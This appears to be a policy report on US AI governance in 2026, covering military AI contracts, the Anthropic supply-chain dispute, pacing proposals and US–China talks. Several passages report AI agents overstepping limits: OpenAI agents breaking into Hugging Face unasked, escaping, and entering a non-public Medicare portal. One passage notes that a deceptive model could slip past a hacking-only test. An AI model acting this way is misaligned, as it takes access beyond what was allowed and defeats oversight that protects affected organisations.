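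In July the American center and the British institute jointly ran a small set of cyber tests on Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Another test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

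Testing Chinese models is useful for safety, particularly when anyone can download them, and the United States isn't the only country that does it. The British institute, UK AISI, had already tested the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 because, it said, they were candidates for the most capable open-weight system in cyberattacks. Unlike the British institute, the American center is also tasked with studying the state of the competition itself. Its public evaluations are an imperfect guide to its work because its tests of American models may stay private.

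Cooperation between the two countries has therefore continued under the institutes' new names. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose launch the American government announced during the Seoul summit in 2024, has also continued. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security".

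The American center's position worsened during 2026. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly out of hostility to his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. By November the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference with the center's findings, while others thought the connection might bring it more attention and money.

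Transformer reports that in June the administration also stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The ban cannot have been complete, because the Kimi K3 results came out the following month. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that the center no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Rivalry with China does not explain this well, since an administration that wanted only to beat China would presumably publicize the faults of Chinese models.

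A better explanation is that testing had become a matter for security agencies. Lutnick had put the center in charge of unclassified evaluations. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. Officials from other parts of the government also dominated that summer's decisions about which models companies could release. If national security is the main reason to test a model, an intelligence agency with secret information and a much larger budget has a stronger claim to do it than a small civilian office used to publishing its results.

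For the United States, the evidence favors the view that the government narrowed the center's purpose and tied it to national competition. The view that the change protected the center has some support, because an administration hostile to talk of safety kept the office and many of its experts. In June 2026 a House committee also approved a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million a year, about a quarter of the British level. But neither the new name nor the security tasks protected the center's leaders or its freedom to publish. Secrecy also makes it harder to argue publicly for slowing AI, because legislators can't consider warning signs they don't see.

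The center's defenders in Congress appealed to the same rivalry. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the center keep publishing. One reason he gave was that it had exposed security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Khanna's letter in August was almost entirely about Chinese AI, and neither he nor Budd asked what the center had found about American models.

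## Military contracts with frontier AI companies

Armed forces and intelligence agencies buy AI models as well as testing and restricting them, though for years the leading companies were reluctant to sell. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir took over much of the work, and Maven grew into the system that American forces now use to sort intelligence and identify possible targets.

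OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. It kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. By December 2024 it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win.

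In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in July it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling. The department can spend much less than the ceiling. Anthropic was the furthest along in classified work. Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

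As of December 2026, Claude is no longer on the Pentagon's classified systems, where it was once the only frontier model. Google's Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, an unclassified platform for Pentagon staff that opened in December 2025, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it in the summer of 2026. Newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok also run in Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

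### How procurement creates constituencies

A weapons contract gives many people a reason to want the next one. Soldiers and analysts build their routines around a system and resist losing it. Program officials need a successor to keep their budget and staff. Contractors have hired engineers and built plants for the program, legislators want to protect the plants in their districts, and investors have bought shares expecting further orders. These people don't have to be cynical to want the program to continue, because they can all see what they would lose if it were cancelled, while the savings would be spread thinly across all taxpayers.

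Nick Kotz's *Wild Blue Yonder* (1988) follows this process through the history of the B-1 bomber. President Carter canceled production in 1977 because cruise missiles fired from older aircraft could do the job more cheaply. But he let the test flights continue, which kept the plane's supporters and some of its engineers in place. Rockwell, the main contractor, had spread subcontracts over 48 states. In 1981 President Reagan revived the bomber and ordered 100. Reagan wanted a large military buildup anyway, but the contracts helped keep a program in place for him to revive. A halt to AI that stopped companies from releasing new models but let them go on developing them would be open to reversal in a similar way.

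The comparison with AI is weakest for contractors and legislators. Production of an AI model is not spread over 48 states. Data centers bring construction work and tax revenue to many districts, but they mostly serve civilian customers. The military contracts are also small compared with the companies' other business. The table generously assumes that each company received its full $200 million in one year. The revenue figures are approximate and come from company statements and press reports.

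| Company | Revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $400 billion in 2025 | 0.05% |
| Anthropic | $14 billion a year, at the rate of February 2026 | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | $13 billion in 2025 | 1.5% |
| xAI | $0.4 billion a year, at the rate of late 2025 | Nearly 50% |

Of the four companies, only xAI might now depend on Pentagon money. In February 2026 it became part of SpaceX, an established military contractor that already earned billions of dollars from government launches. The other three could lose their Pentagon agreements without much damage to their finances. Their investors spend heavily on elections to protect a commercial market rather than military contracts.

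The Pentagon's dependence on AI companies looks more important than their dependence on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on a single model had been a mistake, because its maker might have fallen behind the frontier and left American forces with an inferior model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for the department to field new models within 30 days of their public release. An organization with that goal needs a steady supply of new models, and its leaders would see a limit on development as a threat to their plans.

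The users' views are harder to interpret. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official wanted to use AI, but was mainly complaining about the government's software, which didn't allow building agents or connecting a model to email. Better access to existing models would have solved much of the problem.

### The dispute with Anthropic

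In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was talking with Anthropic about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told the company to remove every restriction on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The company gave up most of the remaining limits but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

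Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended these limits in emails to Michael. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth answered that no vendor should have a veto over military operations. The objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and because a commander needs to know in advance what equipment will be available. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

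On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the clause. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had designed with foreign sabotage in mind. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

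Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments like Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two procurement laws. On March 4, Michael sent Amodei revised contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

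The ban on other companies was a much greater threat to Anthropic than the loss of its own contract. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it might lose business worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers later retreated from Hegseth's announcement and told the California court that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the department. The Pentagon's leverage over a company like Anthropic therefore comes more from its power over the company's other customers than from its own spending.

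### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in California over one of the procurement laws and in Washington, D.C., over the other. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in her case, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it, or see what the department asks it to do. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

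Lin concluded that Hegseth had misapplied the law and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. She pointed out that the government was still discussing with Anthropic how to use its new Mythos model, and that the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the exclusion. The judges weighed the financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains AI during an active war. On September 25 they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that it requires no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic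 shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version. The judges assumed the military would need newer versions and thought the department could not be expected to use systems "trapped in amber".

The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Gregory Katsas, in the passage printed in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025, and the department had still given it a contract. Hegseth acted only after the company refused the clause. This is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke him, but it doesn't explain why he tried to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which would not have protected military networks. The refusal probably started the conflict, and anger at Anthropic's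 public stance made the penalty harsher.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deliberate subversion and could not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between the secretary's demands and the label.

For now, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. They claimed that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, so both sides invoked national security. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is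 Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

### Whether a supplier can refuse

Anthropic has continued to refuse the clause, even though it lost its military business and the government used export controls in June to make it temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. A company that depended on defense contracts could hardly have held out.

The refusal did not deprive the military of frontier AI for long. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, but both companies remained suppliers. OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

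Replacing Claude took about seven months. The 180 days ran out around September 1, and on September 10 Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched months earlier. Several sources told the BBC, however, that Claude was still in use until early October, including in operations against Iran, and a former official described removing such a deeply integrated system as painful, according to a Taiwanese report that relays the BBC's findings (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but he and Michael both had an interest in making the switch look easy.

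Even by the account less favorable to the department, it missed its own deadline by only about a month. By contrast, an air force could not change the maker of its main fighter in seven months. The military now depends on frontier models, but not on any one company's. Its new policy of buying from several suppliers will make the next refusal less disruptive.

This gives advocates of slowing AI only limited encouragement. Anthropic refused two uses of Claude but kept building stronger models and offering them to the government. No supplier has yet told the Pentagon that it won't build the next model, and a company that did so alone would presumably lose its place to a competitor, as Google did in 2018. If all the leading developers refused together, the Pentagon would have no replacement to buy. The government might then turn to the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use to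 obtain an existing product. Nobody has tested whether the act could force a company to develop a new one.

### Military use and the standard of safety

Military demand could also affect how safe a model has to be before anyone uses it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an AI arms race is weakening safety standards that engineers developed during the nuclear arms race. In fields such as nuclear power and aviation, safety work starts from a threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that experts should measure risks, and that in a democracy the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

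Once a threshold exists, engineers have to show that a particular system stays below it when used for a particular purpose. One common scale for safety functions has four levels. At the lowest level, a function may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%.

Khlaaf and Myers West contend that AI companies test general abilities without first agreeing on a risk threshold, describe the results as evidence of safety, and cite competition with China as a reason to deploy quickly. These tests can't show that a model is fit for choosing targets, just as an aviation authority couldn't certify vehicles in general. They think the Pentagon has taken the same approach. Its task force on generative AI assessed models by their capabilities, and a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it. Because civilian regulators sometimes borrow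 military standards, a lower military standard could spread to civilian uses.

One reply is that military rules can be stricter than commercial ones. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons called for realistic testing and, for many such weapons, review by senior officials before use. No comparable federal rule covers an ordinary chatbot. Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting before receiving a top-secret clearance, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before approving it for operations.

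This reply is partly right, and Khlaaf and Myers West would accept much of it, since they want the Pentagon to apply the strict standards it already has. But clearance vetting deals mainly with secrets, and a company that guards secrets well can still sell an unreliable product. The tests of Claude described in Lin's ruling give the model realistic prompts and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do.

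The Anthropic dispute complicates their account of who is lowering the standard. They mostly blame AI companies, but here a company warned that its product was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and the department objected to putting that limit in a contract. The clause Hegseth wanted would not have put Claude in charge of a weapon, since the department's own testing rules would still have applied, but it would have left the decision entirely to the department. Under Starr's principle, neither a defense secretary nor a chief executive has the final word. Congress could set thresholds for military AI by law.

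## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and the answer that China would win

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the AI industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had publicly agreed by that night. This directly tested the disarmament argument, because the people asking to slow down ran the companies that were supposed to win the race.

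In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

### Amodei's three steps

The first step is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Without a way for outsiders to check, a company's promise to go slowly is worth little. Anthropic committed to this step at once and called on governments to require it of the other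 companies.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, even if their motive is safety.

Last, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent they could verify compliance. Amodei thought some steps might be much harder than others and didn't insist on taking them strictly in order.

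Amodei wrote that companies would not halt but would go on training models and making technical progress, while taking enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that it is. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are far more informative. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

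In late November, Amodei (2026) went further in rejecting a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gave was that authoritarian states must not build it first. So Amodei, who proposed the slowdown, accepts most of the disarmament argument. He disputes only its premise that slowing down forfeits the lead, and he does so only for pacing, not for a halt.

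Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably (Karpf 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), as did Satya Nadella of Microsoft. They endorsed a slower pace for everyone, and Parekh describes the companies as asking the government to enforce it. A company can support this more easily than slowing down before its competitors do, because it loses little from a limit that binds them equally and might even gain if it is ahead. Karpf pointed out that when Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that racing for market share was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

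### The answers from Washington and Beijing

President Trump did not take up the proposal. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that he had said the main thing that mattered in the AI race was beating China. These are separate objections. If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down even without a rival. The objection about China can be raised even if the danger is real, but the president then has to compare that danger with the danger of losing, which Trump did not do.

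David Sacks rejected an antitrust exemption for the companies. A good argument against one, unrelated to China, is that a few dominant companies allowed to agree on how fast to improve their products would look very much like a cartel. But without an exemption, the second step depends on the government setting the limits itself.

Some commentators called the plan a gift to China. They had a point about the second step, which would bind only companies in democracies and let Chinese laboratories go as fast as they liked until the third step succeeded. Amodei had said that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but his critics could reasonably ask him to support that claim with numbers.

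Chinese officials and experts called the same plan containment. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after Amodei's essay, China described the plan as a "Cold War tactic". Amodei wanted a slowdown that preserved the American lead, and in November he described the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". To a Chinese official, that could easily sound like a request to accept second place in the name of safety.

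The American critics focused on the limits on American laboratories, and the Chinese critics on the limits on Chinese access to chips. A plan with both will look like surrender in Washington and containment in Beijing. Each side's criticism also makes the other's harder to believe, though it doesn't seem to have reassured either side. We would expect this from securitization theory, since each audience judged the proposal by what it did for its rival.

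Jensen Huang had dissented two days before the essay appeared. He was the exception among the best-known heads of American AI companies, and because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips, he also had the most obvious commercial reason to want development to continue at full speed.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. On the Sunday before the visit began, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

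On September 25 and 26, the American and Chinese governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The two official texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". The White House said the two sides had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", which is Trump's term, but the Chinese wording suggests they may not have.

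Neither text mentions slowing down. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which helped them talk in an emergency but did not limit their missiles. Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), while Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

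By early November Trump's position had softened a little. He told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 10 Bessent said in New York that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but he did not commit to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

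That gap matters because a useful alert would often be embarrassing to send. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a swarm of agents, a prompt warning could help American companies defend themselves, but it would also reveal to Washington how capable the agents were and how badly the laboratory had managed them. Governments that see AI as a contest therefore have a reason to delay such warnings. Agreeing in advance on which incidents require a warning would make delay harder to excuse.

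Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to work together on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent said that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Biden and Xi made a similar statement in 2024, but it covered only nuclear weapons. The new one covers more military uses of AI but doesn't stop laboratories from building stronger models.

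BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, a broader outcome that Bessent's account does little to support. The United States had also tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts named these restrictions among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

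The two governments have begun to talk about accidents while continuing to compete over access. This is more cooperation than one would expect from the national framing alone, since an incident channel treats AI as something that could harm both countries without either intending it. But neither government has accepted any limit on how fast its own companies may develop AI.

### Can the United States afford to go slower?

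The claim that pacing would hand China the lead is partly quantitative, and Parrack (2026) tried to estimate the numbers in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research organization Forethought. The study assumes that pacing is a good idea for safety and examines only how much it would harm national security. Its main example of pacing is a cap on the compute that laboratories use for research, while they continue to deploy AI throughout the economy.

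Parrack argues that America's real advantage over China is its compute, which would take years to match, rather than its models' lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, though a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't increase in proportion to compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that if the two laboratories' models were equally capable, the American one would do research about 1.9 times as fast.

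If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power, these two figures imply a power of ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5, or about 0.51. Speed therefore grows roughly as the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs about four times the chips to go twice as fast. We can use the same relationship to estimate the effect of a cap.

| Research compute, relative to the Chinese laboratory | Research speed, relative to the Chinese laboratory | Research speed, relative to no cap | Research compute freed |
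|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times (no cap) | 1.9 times | 100% | None |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | About 75% | 43% |
| Equal | Equal | About 53% | 71% |

With twice China's research compute, the American laboratory would still pull further ahead and could spend more than two-fifths of its research compute on safety and security. With equal research compute, its existing lead would stay the same. On these figures, the United States could slow down by a quarter and still move faster than China.

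Parrack also argues that pacing may slow development less than it seems to, because accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents had entered places including a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, and it has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. A slower pace would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft.

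Laboratories could use the compute they don't spend on research to run more AI workers. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China spends half of its compute on research and the United States matches that amount, China has 0.5 units left for deployment and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. If four American laboratories each matched China's research compute separately, the United States would still have 14 times as much left for deployment.

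The size of the American lead is harder to fit to this model. A laboratory that does research 1.9 times as fast as its rival should gain almost eleven months on it every year. Yet Sacks put the whole American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, after years in which American laboratories had far more compute. One explanation is that compute mattered less when people did nearly all the research, and Parrack does argue that it is becoming more valuable as AI does more of the work. Another is that Chinese laboratories copy much of what they don't discover, in which case faster American research would not produce the growing lead predicted in the table.

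Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four Chinese laboratories of the size used in the comparison combined their chips, they would have 4 units of compute to the American laboratory's 3.5. By the square-root rule, they would do research about 7% faster, even if the American laboratory were uncapped. American companies could easily outdo this by pooling their own chips, but they might need the antitrust exemption that Sacks rejected, so fear of a united Chinese effort is a reason to let them cooperate.

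Export controls might also fail. If the Chinese laboratory doubled its compute, the American laboratory's speed advantage without a cap would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.3 times. A cap fixed at today's Chinese level would then leave the American laboratory behind. Officials could instead raise the cap as China acquired more chips, but they would need to know how many chips China had, including those it smuggled or rented abroad. An American laboratory going at full speed would also lose much of its advantage if export controls failed, so the objection doesn't apply only to pacing.

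The remaining worry is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Suppose China moved three months ahead while the American laboratory was deliberately staying level. Back at full speed, the laboratory would gain about 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over three months. That estimate holds only if the laboratory could switch its compute back at once and being ahead would not make China faster. If AI systems are doing more and more of the research, the side with better models gets more from every chip, and a three-month lead might be too large to close.

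This objection seems to be the most serious, and it counts much more against parity than against a cap at twice China's compute, which leaves a growing margin for error. But the higher cap also leaves less time for safety research. Progress that would take one year at full speed would take about 16 months under that cap and almost 23 months at parity. If critical levels of AI are only a year away, the higher cap adds about four months and parity adds almost 11 months, both less than the extra year or two Amodei wanted.

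Parrack has shown that moderate pacing probably would not hand China the lead, at least while the advantage in chips lasts, which is enough to answer those who say any slowdown would. A longer delay would require China to slow down as well.

### Threatening China into a deal

China has little reason to join a slowdown that preserves an American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) conclude that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling", and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal under which both countries pace themselves. Washington could carry out the threat by tightening its chip controls, for example.

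In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat changes China's payoffs. With the made-up numbers used earlier, a country gets 7 if it races while its rival holds back and 6 if both hold back. A penalty that lowers China's payoff for racing by more than 1 makes mutual restraint the better choice for China. But it doesn't change the American payoffs, so the United States would still get 7 by cheating. To trust the deal, China would need either inspectors inside American laboratories or a penalty it could impose itself, such as cutting off rare earth exports. Amodei's embedded evaluators might eventually help, though Chinese officials are unlikely to rely on evaluators that American companies chose.

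One objection is that threats would confirm what Chinese officials already suspect. They called the original proposal containment even though it came from a company and carried no ultimatum. If Washington threatened to throttle China unless it slowed its AI program, those officials could say they had been right, and advisers who favored cooperation on safety would look naive. Beijing might respond by spending more on its own chips, which would weaken the next threat.

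Goldstein and Salib could reply that Washington already restricts China's access to chips and gets no restraint in return. A threat that comes with an offer is at least less hostile than a restriction that China can do nothing to lift. This is a good reply, but it works only if the United States is willing to ease its restrictions if China complies. Amodei wants to keep export controls in any case, and the administration left them out of the September talks, so China can hardly bargain to have them eased.

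Tightening the rules on chips days before the Shenzhen meeting produced no agreement to slow AI. That isn't evidence against the proposal, because nobody is known to have offered to reverse the change in exchange for a slowdown. The United States has so far used restrictions to stay ahead, and a government that values them for that purpose will be reluctant to trade them away.

### What the China argument blocked, and who slowed down

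The heads of leading laboratories called for a slowdown, and the two governments discussed accidents, despite fear of China. But that fear did help keep a halt off the agenda. Amodei ruled one out partly because of authoritarian states, and Trump would accept guardrails only if they kept the United States from falling far behind. At the beginning of December 2026, the United States had no binding limits on the speed of AI development, although the White House Accord of September 29, a set of voluntary commitments, recommended embedded evaluators like those in Amodei's first step. Antitrust law and Trump's disbelief in the danger were also obstacles to binding limits, so it's hard to say how much of their absence was due to China.

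The argument that China would win changed the terms of the proposals it didn't block. Amodei's November essay asks for a genuine limit on development, a law under which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to questions about China by saying that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to hold China back, and he backs three bills to tighten controls on chips. Supporters of pacing now offer stricter access controls on China in exchange for a development limit at home. That may be good politics in Washington, but it makes the international step harder.

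Even people who want a halt use some of the same terms. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have American laboratories resume as slowly as they could "without losing to China".

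Anthropic has slowed down slightly. It agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and delayed one pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, modeled the effects and found that if Anthropic kept the 14-day period throughout the coming acceleration, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this effect. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

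These measures are small, but unlike a favorable reply, they require Anthropic to give something up. OpenAI also slowed down, but because its agents had escaped, not because it had agreed on a pace with anyone. It is unclear whether SpaceX, Google DeepMind or Microsoft slowed anything. OpenAI's loss of weeks to months probably exceeds what Anthropic has given up voluntarily, so accidents may have slowed frontier AI more in 2026 than the proposal did.

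## US security agencies and model releases, June to December 2026

The Trump administration would not slow AI development, but it had already held back finished models by the time Amodei proposed pacing. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of a third. It acted against these American companies during what officials called a race with China.

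In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. The announcement began the process that led to Trump's executive order of June 2, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

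### The June order

Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to its model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get it next.

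The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait much longer. If a company finished a model on September 1, officials might test it until the end of the month, and banks and power companies might use it through October before anyone else could buy it.

All of this was voluntary. Trump added that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security pointed out that a compulsory system would have needed authority under an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

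The order was also meant to widen access to powerful models. Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate fixes for software flaws. The classified test measures only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers could fall below the threshold, so the order did little to address the risk of losing control of AI.

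### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

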